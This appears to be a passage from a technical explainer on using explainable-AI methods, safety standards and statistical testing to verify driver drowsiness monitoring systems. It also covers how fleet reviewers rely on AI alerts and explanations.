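The 50% figure doesn't isolate the effect of skin tone, because a new dataset usually also has different cameras and lighting. Florez-Zela's six models had F1 scores of at least 0.957, which fell to between 0.21 and 0.78 on a second dataset without retraining. *Bias Remediation in Driver Drowsiness Detection systems using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) tries to correct failures on particular groups with generated images and reports better performance across all groups. Anyone who adopts this fix should test it on real people from those groups, since generated faces may leave out the details that cause the errors.

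In July 2022, a driver in China complained publicly that his Xpeng car kept warning him that he was sleepy or distracted because his eyes were small. Shine, the Shanghai Daily's website, reported that Xpeng's chief executive replied within about two hours. According to Yicai Global's *Driver monitoring systems need to be optimized to detect small eyes*, the company said it was addressing the complaint. Chang Yan, a car commentator, reported similar trouble with General Motors, Nio and Voyah vehicles, one of which blew cold air at his face in winter to keep him awake.

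These reports confirm the complaints but not their cause. An engineer at one carmaker told Yicai Global that the systems most likely failed to recognise some facial types. Pandaily's *Autonomous Driving System Misjudges Small Eyes for Sleepy Eyes* describes a blogger's similar experience with General Motors' Super Cruise in 2018. The company's engineer blamed the blogger's eyes, facial contours and height, and the camera angle. Testing the same driver with the camera at different heights would show how much of the problem came from the angle.

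### Finding faults that nobody suspects

Engineers already know that glasses cause trouble, so they will notice if the frames are bright on a map. Faults that nobody has thought of are harder to spot, and the experiments on whether explanations help find them were done outside driver monitoring.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations on image models that verifiably relied on artificial shortcuts planted in their training data. It covered three kinds of explanation: attribution, scores for named concepts, and lists of the training examples that most influenced an output. None was effective at detecting a shortcut the user didn't already know about, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods could also suggest that a model relied on a shortcut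 when it didn't. An engineer who trusted attribution maps could therefore miss a fault, or spend time trying to fix one that doesn't exist.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective. That is a reason to keep making the maps, but it doesn't show that a verification team would find the fault by looking at them.

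Some shortcuts aren't confined to one part of the image. If the drowsy recordings came mostly from one van with a slightly unfocused camera, the blur would cover the whole picture, and a heat map couldn't show it well. A table of error rates by van, camera unit, time of day and lighting might reveal the problem in minutes. Teams should probably make that table before any heat maps.

A team can also measure how well it finds faults by planting one in a model. For example, one engineer slightly blurs every closed-eye training image, trains a classifier on the altered set, and checks that sharpening the images makes it miss closed eyes. She gives maps from this classifier and from a clean one to colleagues who don't know which is which, and asks them what each model relies on. If they mention blur no more often for the faulty model than for the clean one, the team shouldn't count on the maps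 to reveal that kind of fault.

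## Using explanations as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The engineer who traced missed eye closures to spectacle frames can include evidence such as her paired test and the repeat test on new people. Her heat maps may also belong there, depending on what the case has to show. For machine learning in road vehicles, the main guides are three ISO documents and a method from the University of York.

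### What the four frameworks ask for

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a memory error that freezes the camera image on a frame in which the van driver's eyes are open. The system will then measure no eye closures, however tired he gets. ISO 21448 deals with foreseeable misuse and with systems that perform badly without any fault. For example, a classifier that mistakes a dark spectacle rim for an open pupil is running as its developers built it. ISO 21448 calls this weakness a functional insufficiency and the glasses that expose it a triggering condition.

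Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), exposure, or how often the situation arises (E1 to E4), and controllability, or how easily people can avoid the harm (C0 to C3). Together, the ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, or QM (quality management) for risks too low to need a level. Suppose a team rates the frozen image S3, because a driver who falls asleep may die, and E2. A controllability of C1 ("simply controllable") then gives QM, C2 gives A and C3 gives B. C1 would be hard to defend because a drowsy driver may not be able to avoid the harm.

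A QM label doesn't show that an AI component is harmless. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) examine software that decides whether a road is suitable for hands-off driving. Their fault analysis rated unintended activation QM because the driver stays responsible for the car. Their ISO 21448 analysis of the same feature still found a hazard that could cause severe injuries, which was enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk. Under ISO 21448, teams judge that risk against an acceptance criterion, such as the feature preventing more harm than it introduces, and then break the criterion down into measurable targets for simulation and road tests.

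ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, describes how a triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency, which produces an AI error that can spread through the system. In the van, for example, the rim crosses the eyelid, the classifier labels closed eyes as open, the measured PERCLOS is 10.7% instead of 15%, and no warning sounds. AMLAS, the York method, is guidance for building a safety argument in six stages, from scoping to use in service.

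| Framework | What the team has to show | Where an explanation could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Faults don't create unreasonable risk | Logged indicators can help trace a wrong output to a frozen image or a corrupted value |
| ISO 21448 | The risk from insufficient performance and misuse is acceptable | Heat maps and counterfactuals can suggest triggering conditions to test |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | How AI errors arise and spread, and how the team controls them | Indicators can connect a classifier error to a missing warning |
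| AMLAS | Each stage of the machine-learning work supports the safety argument | Explanations can support the evidence on data, the model and incidents |

The last column lists possible uses, not requirements. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety standards describe outcomes without prescribing methods. ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex that treats explainability as a safety-related property, and it lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its analysis techniques. The binding part is the safety analysis, which must identify the AI errors, faults and insufficiencies. A manufacturer could identify these through controlled tests without using heat maps.

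### The admissibility rubric

Priyadershi and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, propose a way to decide which explanations could count as evidence for which clauses of the four frameworks. They wrote it for autonomous driving. They collected the clauses that call for explanatory evidence, explicitly or implicitly, graded each demand as hard, soft or a gap, and assigned it to a stage in the system's life cycle. From these they derived 19 criteria across seven stages.

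They then scored six types of explanation against every criterion. A type gets 2 points if its output can satisfy the criterion, 1 if it can partly satisfy it and 0 if it can't. The score doesn't depend on the quality of any particular explanation. For example, one criterion requires "a directed causal path from input condition to hazardous behaviour". SHAP scores 0 because its output is a ranked list, which contains no paths. A counterfactual scores 1 because it implies one path at a time.

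A structural causal model scores 2. This is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with an equation for each variable. The rubric also includes causal tracing, which follows an effect back to its causes, and chain-of-causation text, in which a driving model states its action, the target and the reason as it decides. These are the totals over all 19 criteria:

| Type of explanation | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
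| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation text | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To judge a stage, Priyadershi and colleagues compare the better of the two causal types with the best of the other four:

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) ÷ (2 × number of criteria)

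Hazard identification has four criteria and a maximum score of 8. The structural causal model scores 8, and the best non-causal type, the counterfactual, scores 3. The gap is 5 points, or 62.5% of the maximum. A stage is classed as "causal-necessary" if the gap is at least 30%, so hazard identification qualifies.

| Stage | What the criteria cover | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard identification (4 criteria) | A directed chain of causes, the size of the effect, control of confounding, a list of triggering conditions | Causal-necessary, gap 62.5% |
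| Safety requirements (2) | Defining the safety requirements | Tie; SHAP is admissible |
| Data management (3) | Gaps in the data, completeness and representativeness, links from triggering conditions to data requirements | Causal-necessary, gap 50% |
| Model development (1) | Building the model | Chain-of-causation text scores highest |
| Verification (2) | Checking the model | Tie; SHAP and Grad-CAM are admissible |
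| Monitoring in use (3) | A signal fast enough for the vehicle, detection of anomalies, a continuously updated safety indicator | Structural causal model and chain-of-causation text tie at 4 of 6 |
| Incident investigation (4) | Location of the fault, root cause or symptom, known or unknown trigger, support for updating the safety case | Causal-necessary, gap 50% |

The three causal-necessary results hold for any threshold up to 50%, and each stays above 30% if any single score changes by one step. One stray score therefore can't explain them, but the same people wrote the criteria and did the scoring. They plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring.

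The results also depend on what "cause" means. Where a standard requires a causal analysis, Priyadershi and colleagues take it to mean causation as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines it, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. Pearl separates what usually happens when X is present from what happens when someone sets X:

E[Y | X = x] is not in general equal to E[Y | do(X = x)]

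Drivers who wear thick frames may have more missed closures because they are older and have heavier eyelids, which would make the left side high even if the frames caused no misses. The right side is the result of putting frames on people. Priyadershi and colleagues say that SHAP describes only the left side. This is true of causes in the cabin, since attributions over pixels can't show the effect of wearing frames. It is less clearly true of the model itself, because SHAP with fixed reference values sets the model's inputs and records the resulting score.

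### When the admissible method does worse

A structural causal model would get full marks for containing arrows even if every arrow were wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this, and their pilot study shows how much it matters. They altered each of 1,996 driving clips with seven disturbances, such as brightness, fog and rain, and measured how far a driving model's planned path moved. They then fitted a causal graph to the results.

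Only three of the seven disturbances appeared in the graph as causes of path changes. A looser statistical threshold added a fourth, fog. Comparing the clean clips with the altered ones showed an effect for all seven. SHAP ranked the disturbance that was present among its top five inputs in 52.9% of the matched cases where the car's path changed but its stated reasoning didn't. In one of these cases, SHAP ranked brightness eighth even though extra brightness had shifted the path by 32 metres.

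The comparison of clean and altered clips is an experiment, because the researchers added the disturbances themselves, to the same clips. It estimates the effect of setting X, so it is stronger evidence than the paper suggests by classing it as correlational and possibly useful for screening. The paired test with spectacle frames is also an experiment. It gives a quantified effect with the person held constant, which two of the hazard-identification criteria require, but it isn't among the six types in the rubric. A driver monitoring team can put glasses on people and take them off again, so it needs a causal graph much less than the rubric suggests. A graph might be worth building for conditions that nobody can set, such as real sleep loss over a week of night shifts.

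### Which criteria carry over to driver monitoring

The criteria on triggering conditions and on data carry over almost unchanged. A team needs to list conditions such as low-set glasses frames, lens reflections and hands in front of the camera, and to know whether the data contain enough people for each one. The criteria on locating a fault and on separating causes from symptoms also carry over. In the van, for example, "PERCLOS was below the limit" describes a symptom.

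The directed chain applies to driver monitoring only as far as the warning. An automated car that misjudges a scene steers or brakes wrongly by itself, whereas a driver monitor that fails usually does nothing, and harm follows only if the driver then drifts out of the lane. Even a correct warning may not make the driver stop. No explanation of the model covers how drivers respond to warnings, so the team needs evidence about that too.

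The safety indicator for monitoring in use is harder to build for driver monitoring than for a driving model. A driving model's planned path can be compared with what the car and the traffic did a second later, but there is normally no way to tell in service that an unwarned driver was drowsy. Some scores also don't transfer to driver monitoring. The chain-of-causation column is irrelevant to ordinary eye-state classifiers because they don't produce that text. Grad-CAM could not run on the driving model in the pilot, but it does run on the convolutional networks common in driver monitoring.

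*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, argues that explanation methods aren't yet ready to support safety-related use, partly because researchers concentrate on images more than on tables and time series. This gap matters for driver monitoring because the decision to warn a drowsy driver depends on a time series.

### SAFEXPLAIN

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, tried to fit AI into existing safety engineering. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated its six partners. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) describes the project's management process, which is an annex to conventional functional safety management. A company keeps its usual V-shaped lifecycle, in which each design step has a matching test step, and adds steps for the data, the training and the trained model in operation.

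According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's report to the European Commission, the process distinguishes three degrees of responsibility for the AI. The AI may supply extra safety information, intervene in managing safety, or carry out the safety function itself. A drowsiness score shown only to a fleet reviewer would fit the lowest degree. A score that makes the car slow down would need far stronger evidence, even if the same network produced it.

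AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023), on the project's railway work, describes two uses for explanations in the safety process. They may provide evidence during certification that an AI-based sensor was properly trained, and they may help diagnose problems in operation. For an eye-state classifier, heat maps and counterfactuals would mostly be useful for certification, because they are slow and someone has to interpret them.

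Diagnosis in operation relies on faster checks. CORDIS lists three questions for them to answer:

- Is the input unlike the training data? A driver in ski goggles would be an example.
- Is the model unreliable here even though the input looks familiar?
- Does the input contain too little information, as when a hand covers one eye?

SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released a companion library, DLLib, that contains tools of this sort. One makes several slightly altered copies of an image, keeping its meaning the same, and compares the model's outputs. Another flags inputs, outputs or internal activity outside the range found in training. A supervisor program can use these checks to decide when to distrust an output. The checks don't show what the output depended on, so they aren't explanations in the sense that heat maps and Shapley values are.

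None of the project's case studies was a driver monitoring system. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes a simulated car that detects lanes and objects, with a separate component that checks for poor perception. The document demonstrates an architecture and reports no error rates. An earlier demonstration covered small versions of the automotive, rail and space cases. HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025) calls these versions "toy examples".

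The space case gives the most specific result. A model estimated a satellite's position from camera images as a simulated spacecraft approached it, while the team added sensor noise, delayed frames and deliberately changed the model. AIKO led this case, and its *SAFEXPLAIN* says the diagnostics detected every anomaly. It does not give the number of trials or the false-alarm rate, and the team chose the anomalies itself, so the claim is weak evidence even about spacecraft. A driver monitoring team could reuse the process and the idea of a supervisor, but it would have to produce all its own performance evidence.

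### An argument about drivers who wear glasses

If the safety case for the van's system claims only that "closed eyes are detected in drivers who wear glasses", a single detected blink would satisfy the claim. A version that testing could disprove is "for at least 95% of the fleet's drivers who wear clear glasses, the classifier detects at least 90% of closed-eye time". Because this version allows the classifier to miss up to 10% of closed-eye time, the case should also state that, with a warning limit of 12%, a driver whose true PERCLOS is 13% could register 11.7% and get no warning. A driver at 15% would register at least 13.5% and get one.

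The following argument is invented, as are its limits.

| Sub-claim | Test evidence | Explanation evidence | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The test drivers and their glasses resemble those in the fleet | A survey of frames, lenses and seating positions | None | A common type of frame that nobody wore in the test |
| At least 95% of such drivers reach 90% detection | 59 randomly chosen drivers, none of them in the training data, who all reach it | None | One driver below 90%, or a test driver who turns up in the training data |
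| The classifier doesn't achieve this by labelling too many eyes closed | The same drivers with eyes open, including while looking down | Indicators beside marked video of the errors | Frequent downward glances counted as closure |
| Frames don't cause missed closures | The same people with and without frames, worn at several heights | Heat maps that pointed to the rim, and edited images in which only the rim changes | Detection that drops when the rim crosses the eyelid |
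| The system reports "no valid measurement" when a reflection hides the eye | Recordings with strong reflections, compared with the log | None | Hidden eyes labelled "open" |
| The vans run the version that passed | A version identifier and a replay of test recordings on the van's computer | None | Outputs that differ by more than an agreed tolerance |

The test uses 59 randomly chosen drivers. If 5% or more of all drivers would fall below 90% detection, the chance that all 59 pass is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. If all 59 pass, the team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of drivers would reach 90% detection. If one driver fails, the team needs a larger test, and it can't drop that driver from the sample for wearing unusual glasses.

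Explanations appear in two of the six rows. If the assessor struck them out, the argument would no longer explain why the classifier used to fail, but the tests would still support the claim about detection. Without the tests, only some heat maps and edited pictures would be left to support that claim.

Explanations are more useful for finding possible failures than for confirming that the system works. Suppose the system passes its test on all 59 drivers, but slightly darkening the rim of a driver's glasses in an edited image cuts the "closed" score from 0.93 to 0.55, just above the cut-off of 0.50. The test result is still valid for those drivers, but the edit suggests that a darker frame could reverse the label. The engineer can check by buying such a frame and testing the system with it. One confirmed failure of this kind would narrow the safety claim, whereas a hundred saliency maps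 highlighting the eyelids would add very little support. An assessor should therefore ask which explanations worried the team and what the team did about them.

The case should also say how each explanation passed the faithfulness tests, with the fill and the random ranking used for comparison.

### Kilometres that explanations can't replace

Explaining individual outputs can't establish claims about how often something happens. INSIGHT, a Swedish project led by Halmstad University, is developing a system that detects impaired driving. Vinnova's *Impairment Navigation through Systematic Investigation & Glance Habit Tracking* (2024) gives its target as fewer than 10 false events per million kilometres. The project also aims to detect 95% of drowsiness in three existing datasets combined, and 95% of impairment events in a new dataset that includes people imitating severe distraction and medical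 problems. It uses explainable AI in developing the algorithms, but all of these targets are measured by counting right and wrong detections.

Suppose false events occur independently and at a constant rate λ per kilometre. The chance of none in d kilometres is:

P(no events) = e^(−λd)

The target corresponds to λ = 0.00001. To have 95% confidence that the rate is below this, the team needs a distance at which a system that only just missed the target would have had no more than a 5% chance of a clean record:

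d = −ln(0.05) ÷ 0.00001 ≈ 300,000 km

The minimum of 300,000 km assumes no false events. After one false event the required distance rises to about 474,000 km, and after two to about 630,000 km. Even a system with a true rate of 5 per million kilometres, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of covering 300,000 km without a false event, so the team should plan for more driving than the minimum.

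The independence assumption is doubtful here because false alarms cluster in particular people. Suppose most of them come from the one in 20 drivers whose eyes or glasses trigger them. If ten drivers cover 30,000 km each, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is in this group, and a clean record would then be weak evidence about a larger fleet. The same total distance spread over 300 drivers would be much better evidence.

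Explanations can help reviewers judge whether a particular warning was false, and they may show that five false alarms had one cause. If the team fixes that cause, the result is a new system, and the distance driven before the fix counts as evidence for it only to the extent that the team can argue the change affected nothing else.

### Monitoring after release

AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 both cover the system in use. Kuznietsov and colleagues propose SafeX, a framework for automated driving that attaches a monitor to each module and uses the same information to answer people's questions. In the van, SafeX would check the face finder, the eye-state classifier and the drowsiness estimate separately. An alarm from the face finder's monitor would save the reviewer from puzzling over a strange PERCLOS value. SafeX is still a design, though, and there is no evidence yet that it would catch faults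 in a cabin.

Simple counts are a good start. Suppose a fleet normally gets 40 drowsiness warnings a month and then gets 62. If warnings are independent, the monthly count should vary by about √40, or 6.3, so 62 is about 3.5 standard deviations above normal. In the logs, most of the extra warnings came from ten vans whose cameras a workshop had just refitted, and the measured lid gap in those vans shrank on the day of the refit. The camera angle is therefore the most likely cause, and a technician can check it with a ruler.

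A fleet operator could also track average Shapley values, but these can change even when the model hasn't. The average for "time of day", for example, will rise in December if the vans drive more in the dark. A shift in attributions is a reason to check error rates, but it isn't itself a fault.

A drop in warnings deserves as much attention as a rise, and it is harder to investigate. In the earlier example with 1,000 ten-minute stretches of driving, 935 produced no warning, and 4 of those contained missed drowsiness. A reviewer who sampled these stretches at random would watch about 234 of them, or 39 hours of video, for each miss. Sampling the hours after midnight and the ends of long shifts would find misses faster. If privacy rules prevent a fleet from keeping this video, it would need volunteers who agree to be recorded.

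### Re-verification after updates

Which tests a team has to repeat depends on what it changed. If it moves the PERCLOS limit from 12% to 11%, it has to repeat the tests of warnings but not those of eye-state recognition. If it retrains the classifier, it has to repeat both. Converting an unchanged network to run on a cheaper chip can alter its scores slightly, so the team should at least replay the old recordings and compare the outputs.

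The comparison should be driver by driver, because an update can raise average closed-eye recall from 0.94 to 0.95 while one driver's recall falls from 0.92 to 0.60, if many others gain a little. As with the fix for spectacle frames, some of the test drivers should be new each time.

If an update changes the heat map, any part of the safety case that relied on the old map is out of date. The update isn't necessarily worse, since equally accurate networks can use different cues. In the glasses argument, the engineer would have to repeat the edited-image test even if detection had stayed the same for everyone.

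### Records for an incident investigator

Suppose the van leaves the road at 02:25 without a warning. The investigator wants to know what the system computed and why. Researchers have asked the same question about automated cars, and *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) considers whether explanations could answer it. A University of York document describes a recommendation that automated systems be open to questioning after an incident, with key data stored from before, during and after it. The document criticises the recommendation for giving too little detail.

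For a driver monitoring system, the detail would have to include:

- the exact software version, network weights and settings, including whether the driver had silenced warnings;
- the camera frames for the whole PERCLOS window, with their times, exposure and any gaps;
- the steering, speed and clock signals that the system used;
- the driver's learned baseline and any other values carried over from earlier in the trip;
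- every intermediate result, from the lid gap to the final score, with a flag for invalid measurements.

The baseline is easy to forget, but an investigator who replays the video through a freshly started system will get the wrong one and perhaps a different output.

A unit that saves data only when it issues a warning will have no record of cases where it should have warned but didn't, so a crash or a sudden lane departure must also trigger a save. That requires a short rolling buffer of images, which the manufacturer has to reconcile with the EU limits on recording. Storage is a smaller obstacle. Two eye images of 64 by 64 pixels take about 8 kilobytes per frame, so a minute at 30 frames per second takes about 15 megabytes before compression.

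If only the indicators survive, the investigator can recompute the final decision and find a counterfactual, such as the one extra slow closure that would have set off the warning, but she can't find out whether the classifier missed closures behind the spectacle rim. Later signals may reveal little about the original disturbance. In a pilot, Priyadershi and colleagues trained a model to identify that disturbance from its effects further down the chain. It was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the most common disturbance (30.8%).

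Once she has the full record, she should replay it and compare the result with the logged score before making any heat map or counterfactual. If the log has 0.41 and the replay gives 0.58, she isn't running the same computation that ran in the van, and any explanations she produces will describe the replay rather than the original computation.

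## Giving explanations to the people who oversee the system

An investigator can spend months replaying the van's last minutes. The people who oversee the system in service have far less time and usually can't run the model. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of decisions shared between people and AI, describe oversight as a rule with two possible results:

ρ(x, y, z, f) = accept or reject

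Here x is the input, y is the model's output, z is information the overseer has and the model lacks, and f is the model. Often the overseer has no access to f, or ignores it, and decides from x, y and z. For the van's fleet reviewer, x is the video clip, y is the label "drowsy", and z might be that the driver sounded wide awake on a call ten minutes ago. An explanation gives the reviewer a small part of f, such as which measurement crossed which limit. This should help, but in several experiments outside driving, explanations mostly made people agree with the AI more often.

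### What fleet monitoring centres do

Much of the public information about this work comes from vendors. Seeing Machines sells Guardian, an add-on system for lorries and other fleet vehicles. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, Guardian issues an alert after a slow eye closure of 1.5 seconds, or typically after the driver looks away for four or five seconds. The driver hears an alarm and may feel the seat vibrate. The camera starts recording only when it detects an event, and the unit sends the data to a monitoring centre.

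Seeing Machines claims that its analysts review and classify every event around the clock and notify the fleet within minutes of confirming fatigue. The analysts then start an intervention plan that the company has drawn up with the customer. The fleet's managers may tell the driver to take a break or end the shift, and they can look up the video later in a web portal. An analyst's quick classification can therefore lead to a phone call that night and still be in the record when a manager opens it months later.

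IEEE Spectrum describes dash cams from three other vendors (Samsara, Motive and Nauto) that can contact a fleet manager if the driver still looks drowsy after the alert in the cab. The manager should get fewer cases this way, but will get each one later.

ITS International's *Seeing Machines addresses driver fatigue* reports Seeing Machines' own figures, which are that alerts in the cab reduce fatigue by more than 60% and that the monitoring centre takes the total reduction above 90%. If the company counted events that its own cameras detected, the figures leave out every episode the cameras missed and include any improvement that came from drivers learning what sets off the alarm.

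In its *Review of Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology* (2019), Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator recommends using the technology as part of a fatigue risk management system, an employer's wider arrangements, such as those for rosters and rest.

### What to show for each task

The times and powers below are typical, but fleets differ.

| Task | Time and authority | Show at once | Show on request |
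| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet reviewer judging an alert | Seconds to minutes; may dismiss it, phone the driver or pass it on | The preceding minute of video with closures marked, PERCLOS and its limit, and the share of the minute with a valid eye measurement | What would have prevented the alert |
| Manager acting on a driver's record | Days; may change a roster, arrange coaching or start disciplinary action | Confirmed and rejected alerts per 100 hours, by time of day, with the share of driving in which the camera could see the eyes | Original clips, the reviewers' reasons and the driver's account |
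| Supervisor of test drivers | Seconds during a run, hours afterwards; may end the run | Time looking away from the road, whether the automation is on, and whether the camera can see the eyes | The trend over the shift |
| Driver receiving a warning | A second or two; may stop or carry on | A short message such as "Eyes closing. Take a break" | Details, once parked |
| Driver disputing an alert | Days or weeks; may give an account and ask for another review | Everything the reviewer saw, and the reviewer's decision | The software version and its known weaknesses |

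Test drivers sit in prototype automated cars, ready to take over. If the car misses a hazard, an inattentive test driver will probably miss it too, so their supervisor needs to know about distraction within seconds. The supervisor should treat a frozen or missing gaze reading as a reason to check on the driver, not as evidence that the driver is watching the road.

Confidence is the hardest item to display well. A model's score of 0.80 means an 80% chance that the driver is drowsy only if the model is calibrated, so that about 80% of alerts with that score are real. A model can also be calibrated on average but not for particular groups of drivers. Suppose alerts scored 0.80 are real 84% of the time for nine-tenths of drivers and 44% of the time for the tenth who wear thick frames. The average is 80%, but the displayed score would mislead the reviewer most about the drivers in thick frames,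 whom the system already misreads. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this concern, reporting that calibration drifted persistently when the system was evaluated on its worst-performing groups. Until a fleet has checked calibration for different kinds of driver, it is safer to leave the percentage out.

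It is worth warning reviewers about a known weakness when it is present in the clip. With a message such as "The frame crosses the left eyelid, and this version often misreads such eyes", the reviewer knows what to look for. Reviewers will soon ignore a permanent notice that glasses may affect performance.

The reviewer should also be able to correct the measurements. If the system counted the van driver's six seconds of looking at the delivery screen as eye closure, the reviewer could watch those seconds and untick them. Her screen would then recalculate PERCLOS as 3 ÷ 60, or 5% instead of 15%, and show that no alert would have followed. The reviewer makes this counterfactual herself and can check it in a few seconds.

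### Explanations and over-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect AI advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. A person who relies on AI appropriately can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts accordingly. None of the experiments described below tested people who review driver monitoring alerts, so all the findings come from other tasks.

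The study closest to alert review is about used cars. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to decide whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. An AI model assessed each price and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, a written explanation, or both. Participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, which is close to the time a fleet reviewer might have.

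| What 60 people in each group saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The fuller displays produced more correct decisions, but mainly because participants agreed with the AI more often and the AI was usually right. Anyone who accepted every verdict without reading it would have scored 75%, higher than the average of all four groups. Showing the separate verdicts reduced the rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% (odds ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.99). Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They seemed to lower rejection of wrong advice slightly, from 40.0% to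 37.7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants were swayed mainly when the AI's two separate verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts matched, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. Participants still treated agreement as proof, and seeing the verdicts disagree didn't change their decisions.

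A driver monitoring screen could easily mislead reviewers in the same way. A driver who keeps glancing down at a delivery screen may also let the van drift, so the eye and steering measurements would both point to drowsiness. The two signs would look independent to a reviewer, even though both came from looking at the delivery screen and had nothing to do with sleep. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and stating what the conflict means for reliability. This is sensible, but they haven't tested it.

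Other experiments also found that explanations didn't protect people from bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than people who saw none, whether the suggestion came as a label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. Tutors resisted wrong suggestions better overall, but the two groups didn't differ significantly when suggestions came with written reasoning alone. Professional experience may therefore help fleet reviewers, though fluent written reasoning might reduce that benefit.

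*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) recorded people's answers before and after they saw the AI's suggestion. Among participants with no AI experience whose first answer was right, 73.3% switched to a wrong suggestion when it came with a written explanation. For people with AI experience, bar charts were the most misleading, with 59.0% switching. These are the worst results among several subgroups, and we can't tell from them alone how many people would have switched without any explanation.

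Explanations shown to reviewers should be faithful to how the system works, because an incorrect explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. In *Don’t be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, participants who received correct AI advice with incorrect explanations picked up the faulty reasoning and did worse at the task once they no longer had the AI's help. Similarly, if a system responds to eye closure but repeatedly labels its correct alerts "yawning", a fleet reviewer may learn to dismiss drowsy drivers who don't yawn.

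Other evidence, mostly second-hand, suggests that explanations can help people reject wrong suggestions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier work in which explanations reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions, but only when they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. It also describes a study in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources discouraged people from accepting the wrong ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) contrasts long explanations, which made users more confident but no better at spotting errors, with explanations that showed how the person's reasoning differed from the model's. These findings favour the marked video over a written justification, since a reviewer can check a marked closure by watching it.

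Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, suggest that most of the benefit comes from the AI's advice rather than its explanations. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) found that people did better at classification tasks with explained AI support, but that the explanations weren't the decisive reason. The type of explanation made almost no difference, while a study's risk of bias did affect its result. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) extends the work to 4,589 participants, but it compares explained support with unaided decisions, so any gain could come entirely from the advice. Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that separated the effect of explanations from that of advice and found that explanations had no additional effect on performance. They also cite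 a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### A queue of 1,000 alerts

Explanations can have no effect on average and still cause a change that matters. As a made-up example, suppose a fleet's reviewers work through 1,000 alerts, 200 of them false, without explanations, and then work through a similar queue with explanations.

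| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real alerts accepted | 760 | 784 |
| Real alerts rejected | 40 | 16 |
| False alerts rejected | 120 | 90 |
| False alerts accepted | 80 | 110 |
| Correct decisions | 880 | 874 |

Overall accuracy falls from 88.0% to 87.4%, which few managers would notice. Over-reliance, the share of false alerts that reviewers accept, rises from 40% to 55%. Under-reliance falls from 5% to 2%.

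Signal detection theory can show whether the reviewers became worse at telling real alerts from false ones or just more willing to accept both. Its usual measure is:

d′ = z(share of real alerts accepted) − z(share of false alerts accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Without explanations, d′ is 1.64 + 0.25 = 1.90, and with them it is 2.05 − 0.13 = 1.93 (both totals were calculated before rounding). The reviewers' ability to discriminate hardly changed, so the explanations mainly made them more willing to say yes. The used-car experiment had a similar result, with d′ rising only from about 0.31 with the plain verdict to 0.38 with the fullest display.

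Whether the lower standard is good depends on the consequences. With explanations, the reviewers dismiss 24 fewer drowsy drivers and accept 30 more false alerts. The change is worth having if:

24 × cost of dismissing a real alert > 30 × cost of accepting a false one

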